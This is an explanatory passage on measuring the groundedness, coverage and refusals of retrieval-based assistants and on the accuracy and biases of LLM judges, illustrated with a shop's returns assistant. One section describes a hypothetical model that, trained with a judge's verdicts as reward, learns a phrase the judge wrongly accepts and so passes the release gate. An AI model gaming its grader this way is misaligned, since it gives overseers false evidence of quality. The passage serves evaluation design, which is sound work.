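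Fetching more passages usually raises recall and lowers precision. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, going from three passages to ten raised the hit rate from 82% to 89% on scientific claims and from 53% to 64% on finance questions, but more than doubled the cost. A better hit rate did not guarantee better-grounded answers. In a single run on 80 scientific claims, plain keyword search had a hit rate of 85% and a groundedness of 0.48. Adding a second program to reorder the results lowered the hit rate to 81% and raised groundedness to 0.53. This is weak evidence for either set-up, but it is a good reason to report hit rate and groundedness separately.

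### Checking an answer claim by claim

A customer asks, "Can I return the clearance kettle that came last week, and how?" The shop has just cut its return limit to 14 days, but its index still holds the old policy page.

To score the reply, a language model first splits it into claims, each a short statement that a reader could check without the rest of the reply. "It must be unused, and you'll need your order number" becomes two claims, with "it" replaced by "the kettle". Greetings and other sentences without factual content drop out. The model then compares each claim with the fetched text and decides whether the text supports it. Finally, the software calculates

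groundedness = supported claims / all claims.

The reply about the kettle contains eight claims:

| Claim | Does the fetched page support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can return the kettle | Yes | Yes |
| The limit is 30 days from delivery | Yes | No, it is now 14 |
| The refund is store credit | Yes | Yes |
| The kettle must be unused | Yes | Yes |
| The customer needs the order number | Yes | Yes |
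| Return postage is free | Yes | Yes |
| The credit arrives by email | No | Yes |
| The credit arrives within two days | No | No, it takes five |

The page supports six of the eight claims, so the groundedness is 6/8 = 0.75.

The score depends on how finely the model splits the answer. If it had counted "the kettle must be unused" and "the kettle must be in its box" as separate supported claims, the result would have been 7/9, or 0.78. The team should therefore use the same splitter for the baseline and the candidate.

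A groundedness check also needs a rule for scoring a whole answer. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark that fails an answer if even one informative claim lacks support. The kettle reply would fail under this rule. The rule is sensible for refund policy, but it favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, the shop's candidate would pass 85% of the time with eight claims per answer and 94% with three, even though its claims would be no more reliable.

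### Why a grounded answer can be wrong

The claim that the credit arrives by email is true, but it lowers the score because the fetched page doesn't mention it. The candidate may have learned it from the sixty training answers. The 30-day limit is false, but it raises the score because the outdated page supports it. Six of the eight claims are true, so the share of true claims is also 0.75, but only five claims are both true and supported.

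Once the shop rebuilds the index, the reply should give the 14-day limit. The share of true claims then rises to 7/8 but groundedness stays at 0.75, so a gate that measured only groundedness would have detected neither the fault nor its repair.

True but unsupported claims are still worth flagging. If the shop switches to posting vouchers, the model will keep saying that the credit arrives by email, because no document corrects it. To test whether answers are true, the shop needs reference answers that the returns manager keeps up to date. Code can also check whether the fetched page is the current version, as the release gate in *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) does.

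### A better score for saying less

If the candidate drops the two unsupported claims, its groundedness rises to 6/6 and the reply improves. If it drops everything except "You have 30 days", the score is still a perfect 1/1, but the reply is now wrong about the limit and omits the store credit.

Jacovi and colleagues give examples of answers that are fully grounded but useless. In one, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the reply is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." Their benchmark therefore uses judges to disqualify answers that don't meet the request. This lowered models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. But an answer was disqualified only if all three judges agreed, so the rule removes only the worst cases and might well let through an answer like "You have 30 days."

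A stricter remedy is to measure coverage, the share of the necessary facts that the answer states correctly. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, did this with explanations of tactics in Formula 1 motor racing, because software can work out from the timing data which facts each explanation should contain. He had six models write explanations and combined the two measures in the F₁ score (no relation to the sport),

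F₁ = 2 × groundedness × coverage / (groundedness + coverage),

which is high only when both are high. These are three of the results in Portuguese:

| Model | Groundedness | Coverage | F₁ | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 11.7 |

Santillana emphasises that the most grounded model, Grok, came last on F₁. That is fairly weak evidence that the two measures conflict, because Grok led GPT-5.5 on groundedness by only 0.001, and five of the six models had F₁ scores between 0.61 and 0.65. Claude's result is more convincing, because in both Spanish and Portuguese it was the least grounded of the six and had the highest F₁. The measures conflicted much less in English, where the two most grounded models also had the two highest F₁ scores.

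Telling a model to be complete may not help. When Santillana asked five models to state every fact the data supported, average coverage in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. The shop still has to measure coverage, even if it instructs the assistant to mention every condition. It can list the required facts for each test question, much as it did for its rubric. If the kettle question requires the time limit, the store credit and the rule about unused goods, the answer "You have 30 days" covers one of the three facts under the old policy and none under the new one.

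Refusals need a separate count. "I don't know, please contact support" contains no factual claims, so its groundedness is 0/0. If the software treats that as a perfect score, an assistant that refuses every question gets full marks. If the software skips refusals, the average doesn't show how often the assistant refuses. The shop should test whether the assistant answers questions that the shop's documents cover and declines questions that they don't, such as whether the shop repairs old kettles.

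The best balance between answering and declining depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models decline general-knowledge questions asked without documents. OpenAI's o3 declined 1.9% and answered 57.0% correctly, while GPT-5 declined 13.3% and answered 55.7% correctly. Of the questions each model did answer, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%. A shop that has to honour its assistant's promises may prefer the model that declines more often.

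The shop also wants its assistant to cite the policy, and a citation can be wrong even when the claim is right. Code can check that "Returns Policy, section 2" exists and was among the fetched passages. A judge can then check the claim against that section alone, to catch replies that take a fact from one page and cite another.

### How well do automatic checkers match people?

Es and colleagues first tested RAGAS on 50 Wikipedia pages. They had ChatGPT answer a question about each page, once with the page and once without, and asked people to choose the more faithful answer. RAGAS chose the same answer as people 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT scored each answer from 0 to 10. RAGAS agreed with people 78% of the time on answer relevance and 70% on context relevance. The 95% comes from an easy comparison, because an answer written without the page is likely to contain much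 that the page doesn't support. The shop's baseline and candidate are both given the page, so the differences between their answers will be subtler.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tests the method with a newer judge, GPT-5.1, on 50 individual answers. Two human experts' scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and above 0.77 with the judge's. The judge was slightly lenient, averaging 0.76 against the experts' 0.75 and 0.70.

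Agreement is harder to interpret when nearly all the answers are good. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), a study of a retrieval system in commercial use, people gave 100 answers an average of 4.78 out of 5 for groundedness. The judge's average was 4.82, but the correlation between the human and judge scores was only 0.59. A judge that gave every answer full marks would also have come close to the human average while missing every fault. The shop should therefore test its checker on a set with many bad answers.

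*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023), another early tool, trains small judges on the team's own documents. A language model writes questions and answers from the documents, along with wrong answers that contradict a passage or belong to a different one. Three small models, one for each measure, learn to tell the good examples from the bad. A method called prediction-powered inference then uses about 150 human labels to correct the judges' averages. On a set of real answers, ARES estimated the share with unsupported content to within 2.5 points. That is useful for describing a system, but an error of that size could hide a 2-point regression.

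*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small model trained only to check a sentence against a document. For some of its training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which two sentences together supported a fact, then rewrote them without one of those sentences so that the fact was no longer supported. The best version, with 770 million parameters, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets with human labels. GPT-4 scored 75.3%. Checking all 13,000 test items cost 24 cents, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a checker with 7 billion parameters, later ranked first on LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*.

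Studies differ on how much splitting an answer helps. *MiniCheck* found that breaking sentences into smaller claims raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered the small model's by 1.4, at two to four times the cost. Jacovi and colleagues saw a much larger effect with long answers. When GPT-4o gave one verdict on a whole answer, it passed 94% of the ungrounded ones. When it had to label each sentence and quote the evidence, it passed only 32%, but it also rejected 17% of the grounded answers, up from 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's judgments better with a different format. These results are consistent if most of the benefit comes from splitting an answer into sentences, and splitting the sentences further adds little. A team still has to test the format with its own judge.

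### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers use several public datasets to test such checkers. RAGTruth has about 18,000 answers in which people marked the unsupported words, according to *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The tasks were answering questions, summarizing news and describing data. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists four kinds of error in RAGTruth: obvious and subtle contradictions, and obvious and subtle additions. RAGBench is larger, with about 100,000 examples from five fields, but language models produced its labels, as Zeloni and colleagues point out. FACTS Grounding has 1,719 requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and half of the requests are private.

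A groundedness checker's score depends heavily on who labelled the test answers and how the errors in them arose. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built a benchmark called TRIVIA+, with documents of up to 94,000 characters and several human labels per answer. They scored checkers with F₁, which here is high only when a checker finds most of the bad answers and raises few false alarms. One judge scored 0.93 against labels from a language model but 0.69 against the human labels. A checker they trained scored 0.996 on a dataset of planted errors, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on errors that models had made on their own. If the shop tests its checker only on errors it invented, it may greatly overestimate how well the checker works.

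None of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested reached an F₁ of 0.7 on natural errors in RAGTruth or TRIVIA+. A plain language-model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was competitive with more elaborate methods. On RAGTruth's question-answering part, it found 86% of the answers with unsupported content, but more than half of the answers it flagged had none. On TRIVIA+, its score fell from 0.72 for medium-length documents to 0.62 for those over 5,000 characters.

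The judges in the second version of FACTS Grounding are newer, and they also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human labels on 320 answers. Their published rates work out as follows:

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught, of 68 | Grounded answers wrongly rejected, of 252 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 76% |
| Passing every answer | 0 | 0 | 79% |

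A judge that passed everything would have the highest accuracy but would be useless as a check. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose judges by macro-F1. Both models scored about 65 on this measure, while a judge that passed everything would score 44.

Other approaches look promising but are hard to compare because they use different measures. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) has a separate model read the answer, then checks that model's internal activations for signs of error. On RAGTruth, the best version for each of seven models rated a bad answer as more likely to contain errors than a good one 81% to 84% of the time, even though the largest model was eighteen times the size of the smallest. Wording mattered more in *Just Ask Jev* (2026), where a detector's score on this measure rose from 79% to 88% when the researchers replaced a general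 question with a specific one about faithfulness. They also found that the judge supplying the labels had missed an answer that added "which killed 224 people", a figure absent from the source.

Human labels also contain errors. After two rounds of training, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. *DeepFact* (2026), which checks claims in long research reports, had experts review and correct the benchmark's labels over several rounds, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Its automatic checker reached 83.4%, nearly 25 points more than traditional checkers. The shop can do the same kind of review by having the returns manager recheck each case where the judge and the first human label disagree.

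Most of these tests used judges at least a year older than the best models of late 2026, so a current judge may do better. For now, a flag is best treated as a reason to read the reply. On RAGTruth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly flagged about a fifth of the grounded answers. If only 2% of the shop's replies were ungrounded and its judge made errors at the same rates, only about one in thirteen flagged replies would be ungrounded.

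### Finding the cause of a drop

When the candidate's answers are worse, the team can run both versions twice to find out whether to retrain the model or repair the search. In the first run, each version answers every question from the same saved documents. In the second, each uses live retrieval.

Suppose the shop's model also writes the search query. The baseline would search for "return clearance kettle", but the candidate has learned to be brief and searches for "return kettle". The results might look like this:

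| Documents | Version | Groundedness | Required facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | Baseline | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Saved | Candidate | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Live | Baseline | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Live | Candidate | 0.95 | 0.60 |

With the same documents, the candidate's coverage of the required facts is 10 points lower than the baseline's. If that is more than the usual variation between runs, the model is leaving out facts that are in the documents it was given. With live retrieval the gap grows to 30 points, so the candidate's searches account for about 20 of those points. Groundedness doesn't change, because the candidate accurately repeats whatever it receives. To confirm the diagnosis, the team can give the baseline the passages that the candidate's searches found. If the baseline then omits the store credit too, the passages caused the omission.

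If both versions do worse with live retrieval than with saved documents, the likely cause is a change in the index or the search software since the team saved the documents. The saved set should also include some pages without the answer, to test refusals, and some with altered figures, such as the made-up 45-day limit.

Changing only the model can change groundedness substantially. *LLM Readiness Harness* tested three models on finance questions, giving each model the same five retrieved passages per question. Average groundedness was 0.78 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.67 for GPT-4.1 and 0.39 for GPT-5.2. The hit rate would not reveal this difference, because it measures only the search results, which were the same for all three models.

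This comparison works only if the log contains every passage the model saw. *MuninAI* (2026) compared the groundedness of its research assistant with that of a simpler retrieval system and at first found no difference in three runs with two underlying models. The log had left out the passages fetched at some stages, so the judge could not find the support for claims that relied on them. A rerun of the same questions with a complete log showed a difference. Repeating the experiment had not exposed the mistake because every run's log had the same gap.

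Failed checks can distort the results in a similar way. When Santillana sent too many requests to a model provider, some attempts to extract claims failed and his software scored them as zero, which briefly reversed the ranking of two models. The shop's gate should record a failed check as missing and run it again.

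## How accurate are language models as judges?

The shop's gate now relies on LLM judges to score answers against its rubric and to check claims against the retrieved documents. If a judge makes many mistakes, the gate can release a bad candidate or hold back a good one.

Teams use LLM judges because they are cheap and fast. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five judges from 2026, which cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 comparisons and took three to six seconds for each. At similar prices, the shop's 800 rubric calls would cost less than $6. People are much slower. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), labelling 2,458 criteria took about 500 hours of skilled work, or about 12 minutes per criterion, although the texts were long and two groups labelled each one.

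### The first large comparison with people

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) established the use of language models as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had six models answer MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and asked GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, to pick the better answer from the same pairs. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

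When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The reasoning may have included things they had missed, or it may just have been persuasive.

Agreement was about 70% when the two models were close in quality and approached 100% when they were far apart. A regression gate compares two versions of one model, which are usually close, so agreement there is probably lower than the headline figure of 85%.

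### Raw agreement, kappa and AUROC

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. It flatters a judge when most answers pass. Suppose the returns manager marks 100 of the shop's replies and fails five, and the team then tries two judges on the same replies:

| Judge | Bad replies caught, of 5 | Good replies wrongly failed, of 95 | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
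|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Makes some errors of both kinds | 3 | 4 | 94% | 0.47 |

The useless judge has the higher raw agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, if both raters kept their pass rates but handed out verdicts at random. The second judge passes 93 replies and the manager passes 95, so pₑ = 0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.05 ≈ 0.887, and κ = 0.053 / 0.113 ≈ 0.47.

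Kappa still depends on the mix of good and bad answers. If half the answers were bad and the second judge made errors at the same rates, its kappa would be about 0.56. The team should therefore also check the two error rates. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, which works out to a kappa of 0.74. The judge failed 15% of the answers that people accepted but passed only 3% of those they rejected, so in a gate it would raise many false alarms but let few faults through.

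Some judges give a score instead of a verdict. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. If two bad answers score 3 and 6, and three good ones score 5, 8 and 9, the good answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The proportion of good answers doesn't affect AUROC. Neither does lowering every score by a point, even though that shift could make a gate with a fixed threshold reject everything.

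In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, but this was only 0.51, compared with a raw agreement of 85%. They attribute the gap to chance agreement. However, the raw figure excludes ties and the kappa apparently includes them, so ties probably explain part of the gap.

### Order, length and tone

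Position bias is the tendency to choose an answer because it comes first or second. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested this with pairs of very similar answers, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%.

Position bias has since shrunk a great deal in at least some tests. Lukassen and colleagues counted how many verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. The difference was 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for two older judges representing 2024, and at most six for the five judges from 2026.

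Other tests still find a large position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose between two summaries, and swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of their choices. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 order-dependent results for Claude Haiku 4.5, of which 794 favoured whichever summary came second. Yet Norman and colleagues found only a small position bias in the same model on MT-Bench. One likely reason is that order matters more when two texts are nearly equal in quality. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds more bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and less when models reason at length before answering.

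Early judges rewarded padding. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. All five of the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalize padding, even rejecting a better answer because of it.

A short answer may still be marked down. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places. The longer answers were not padded copies, so they may have contained more useful information, and completeness was one of the marking criteria. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges,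 which is surprising if longer answers are often better. The shop's judge might mark the candidate down for leaving out background that no customer needs.

An answer's tone still affects how language models judge it. Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The rewrites affected the 2026 judges at least as much as the older ones. Tone was the strongest bias the study found in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. These models' typical accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had an emotional tone. Some rewrites may also have made the answer less clear, which would partly justify marking it down.

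The judges also favoured good answers less when an invented citation was attached, and they may have been right to do so. There is less direct evidence on confident tone, though *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists authoritative tone and fluent style among the features that earlier studies found judges to favour.

### Preference for the judge's own answers

In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 seemed to favour their own answers, but had too little data to be sure. A model may also rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. To account for this, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank an answer got from the model that wrote it with the average rank it got from the other seven models.

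All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places in the ranking. This bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of rival answers, but most of that high ranking was justified, because the other judges also ranked its answer highly. Its bias by the fixed-answer measure was 0.97 places.

The judges did not know who had written the answers. When the researchers revealed the names, the preference became slightly weaker, so the judges are probably responding to something in the text, such as style or formatting. Removing the rubric made almost no difference. Judges also ranked answers from their own family (models by the same developer) an average of 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. That average includes the judge's own answers, so it is weak evidence of a separate family effect. *MLLM-as-a-Judge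 Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) finds signs of a family effect among Qwen-based judges of images and text, where nine of 12 pairings of a judge with a related model showed a preference. The physicians' review in the study by Ansari and colleagues is unfinished, so it is not yet known whether physicians would agree with the judges or with their rivals.

Yes-or-no criteria reduce judges' bias toward their own outputs but do not remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, so they knew the right verdict. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate for failures of unrelated models. On programming tests, the ratio was above 1 for most judges and reached 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio is so large partly because it made few mistakes overall,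 judging 97% of these criteria correctly.

On HealthBench, judges' bias toward their own answers shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that deduct points for a fault were more vulnerable to this bias than those that award points, which is a concern for the shop's rule against forbidden promises. Two Llama judges showed the opposite bias, grading their own answers more harshly than others'.

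The shop's baseline and candidate come from the same base model. A judge related to them may favour both, in which case most of the bias will cancel in the comparison. Some may remain because fine-tuning has changed the style the judge responds to, so a judge from an unrelated model family is safer.

### How well do judges check single criteria?

RUVERBENCH, a benchmark that Peng and colleagues released in June 2026, tests how well a judge can decide whether a text meets a single criterion, the task a rubric-based gate depends on. It has 1,615 cases about research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 about the records of coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens and include every command the agent ran.

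Two groups of people labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81). The researchers rechecked the disagreements against the evidence. They had already removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, so the test is probably easier than grading against an ordinary team's first-draft rubric.

Peng and colleagues scored 18 judges by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on met and unmet criteria. A judge that passes everything gets 50. These are some of the results:

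| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, on average | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best judges came close to a single human annotator on both tasks. The comparison slightly favoured the human annotators because their labels helped to form the final labels. On reports, the judges did best on format and worse on logic and facts. On coding records, they had the most trouble with tool use and project rules, which require evidence from many places in the record.

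The researchers found two common kinds of error. In the first, the judge accepts partial evidence as full compliance. In an example based on a real case, a coding assistant correctly refused to reveal a secret key but revealed a hidden instruction in its refusal. The judge passed the reply because the key was safe, although the criterion was about the hidden instruction. In the second, the judge adds a requirement that the criterion doesn't contain. The shop's judge might fail "You have 30 days" for not saying when the 30 days begin, although the rubric allows that omission.

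A judge can be strict on one task and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict about coding records and too lenient about reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to be lenient on both. The shop therefore can't assume that a judge known for being strict will be strict about refund answers.

Peng and colleagues also varied the judging method on a fifth of the cases with six of the judges. A prompt that required explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Judging four or five criteria in one call lowered every judge's score on coding records, often by more than 10 points, but had little effect on reports. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* describes interference between criteria that is consistent with the loss on coding records.

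### Hard tasks and disputed answers

A judge may be unable to do the task it is marking. Norman and colleagues also tested judges on JudgeBench, which covers subjects such as maths and code and where one answer is objectively correct. Kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, a far wider spread than on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th of 21 on JudgeBench. A judge that picks the more pleasing chat answer can therefore be very poor at picking the correct one.

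Even a model that can solve a problem may misjudge someone else's answer to it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to simple maths problems that it could solve when asked directly, because the answers it was judging misled it. The shop's questions are easier, but one about a mixed order with two delivery dates could lead to the same error.

On other subjects, the experts disagree. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that one examiner marked down for omitting the decisive section of the law, while another accepted its reasoning because the section was implicit. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro both identified the omission and judged the reasoning acceptable. Whether they were right depends on which examiner's judgment is used as the standard.

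Disagreement between human graders also limits how often any judge can agree with them. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench verdicts. With two physicians per verdict, a judge can match only one of them when they disagree, so its average agreement with them can't exceed about 89%.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, asked five models to explain what teachers meant in interviews. The ratings from the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed the broad differences that people saw between the models, but often diverged from people's ratings of single passages, especially where the meaning wasn't literal. Han, Shin and colleagues recommend such judges for weeding out weak models. That is easier than detecting small changes between two similar versions of a model, which a gate has to do.

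### When the judge changes between releases

Suppose the shop's baseline passed 92 of 100 questions in March and the candidate passes 87 in June. If the supplier updated the hosted judge in between, the update may account for the whole drop. The team can check by having the June judge mark the baseline's saved answers again. If the baseline now passes 86, the new judge is stricter and the candidate is no worse than the baseline.

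Norman and colleagues warn that suppliers sometimes change hosted models without announcing it. Their tests ran for only five weeks, so they did not measure how often such changes alter verdicts. To detect a change, the shop can keep a few hundred replies with the manager's verdicts and have the judge mark them before every release. Some changed verdicts are normal. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompts twice, the 2026 judges repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts on ordinary user questions.

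Pinning the judge, which means requesting a fixed, dated version, protects against announced updates. Results can still vary with how the supplier serves the model, and the supplier will eventually retire that version. A team can avoid retirement by running an open-weight judge on its own servers. Such a judge need not be much worse, since the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 came second on the research reports in RUVERBENCH, but a large model is expensive to run. The team also has to pin the judge's prompt, because a new prompt can change the results as much as a new model can.

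### When the fine-tune changes the style

A judge's errors are most misleading when they affect the baseline and the candidate differently. Suppose each version answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge passes 90% of the baseline's correct replies and 10% of its wrong ones, or 820 in total. If the candidate's friendlier tone leads the judge to pass 96% of its correct replies, and still 10% of its wrong ones, the candidate gets 874 passes. The gate then shows a gain of 5.4 percentage points, although both versions are equally accurate.

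An experiment by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues shows how quickly training can produce a style that earns higher marks from an automated judge. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 3,000 selected conversations. GPT-4's average mark for its answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its score on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. When they used about 77 times as much training text, the MMLU score reached 47.1, but GPT-4's average mark was almost the same, at 6.00. Some of the first improvement was real, since people also prefer conversational answers. But GPT-4's marks alone would not have revealed the gap of almost 10 MMLU points between the two fine-tuned models.

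The shop can measure this effect with the method Lukassen and colleagues used. Someone rewrites 100 of the baseline's replies in the candidate's style without changing any facts. The judge marks the originals twice and the rewrites once. If nine verdicts change between the originals and the rewrites, and four change between the two markings of the originals, style accounts for about five verdicts in 100. The test should include both good and bad replies, because a tone that earns higher marks does harm only when the reply is wrong.

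### Training and testing with the same grader

Rubrics are now used for training as well as evaluation, as Chen and colleagues recount. A team may therefore train a model with the same judge and criteria that it later uses in the evaluation gate. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* warns that such a model may learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of improving its answers.

Suppose the shop moves from its sixty examples to reinforcement learning, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge's one weakness is that it accepts "conditions apply" as a mention of store credit. The baseline almost never uses the phrase, so when the team checks the judge against the manager's verdicts on the baseline's replies, the judge looks very accurate. During training, the model occasionally writes "conditions apply", gets the reward and writes it more often. By the end, the candidate uses the phrase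 in every reply about clearance items and never mentions store credit, but the gate still passes it on the store credit criterion.

The check failed because the manager had marked only the baseline's replies. A judge's accuracy depends partly on the texts it marks, and training has changed those texts. The team needs new human verdicts on the candidate's replies, as well as criteria and a judge that were not used in training. Choosing the best of ten candidates by the judge's score causes a milder form of the same problem, because it favours candidates whose replies the judge overrates.

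### Swapped order, reference answers and "unknown"

Swapping the order of the answers is the simplest remedy for position bias. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and an answer wins only if it wins both times. This removes wins that depend on order, but a judge that often changes its verdict after the swap will turn many comparisons into ties. Lukassen and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities from both orders for their decision models, which doubled the computation and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Swapping can't help when the judge checks a single reply against a single criterion, because there is no order to swap.

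Stable verdicts can also mislead. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of any judge, at 0.992, but also the strongest position bias, so it kept making the same mistake.

Reference answers help a judge that might not know the right answer. In 20 trials with wrong answers to maths problems, GPT-4 accepted 14 of the answers under the ordinary prompt, six when it first worked through the problem, and three when the prompt included a solution it had worked out separately. This is strong evidence of a benefit, although the trials covered only ten problems.

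A wrong reference, however, can seriously distort a judge's marks. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that some correct student answers got marks near zero when judges were given a deliberately false solution. The judges still ranked answers fairly well. Gemini's rank correlation with human markers was 0.85 without a solution and 0.74 with the false one. But a gate with a pass mark depends on the marks themselves, so a good ranking isn't enough. If the shop cuts its limit to 14 days and forgets to update the reference, the judge will fail every correct reply.

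References can also be too narrow. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that judges tend to accept too many wrong answers when they have no reference, but mark down correct answers that a reference leaves out. The shop's references should therefore list acceptable variations, such as the last date for a return instead of the number of days.

Letting a judge answer "unknown" separates uncertain cases from clear ones, and the decision models provide indirect evidence that this is useful. In most of the bias tests, an irrelevant change reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone and invented citations were exceptions that reversed even confident verdicts. The shop should send "unknown" verdicts to a person and report how many each version receives. If it drops them, a candidate whose replies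 are too vague to mark will look better than it is.

### Why several judges help less than expected

A panel of judges should be more reliable than one judge if its members make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

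The value of a panel depends on φ, the average correlation between two judges' mistakes. For k judges, the number of effectively independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this is 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions:

| Questions | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge |
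|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

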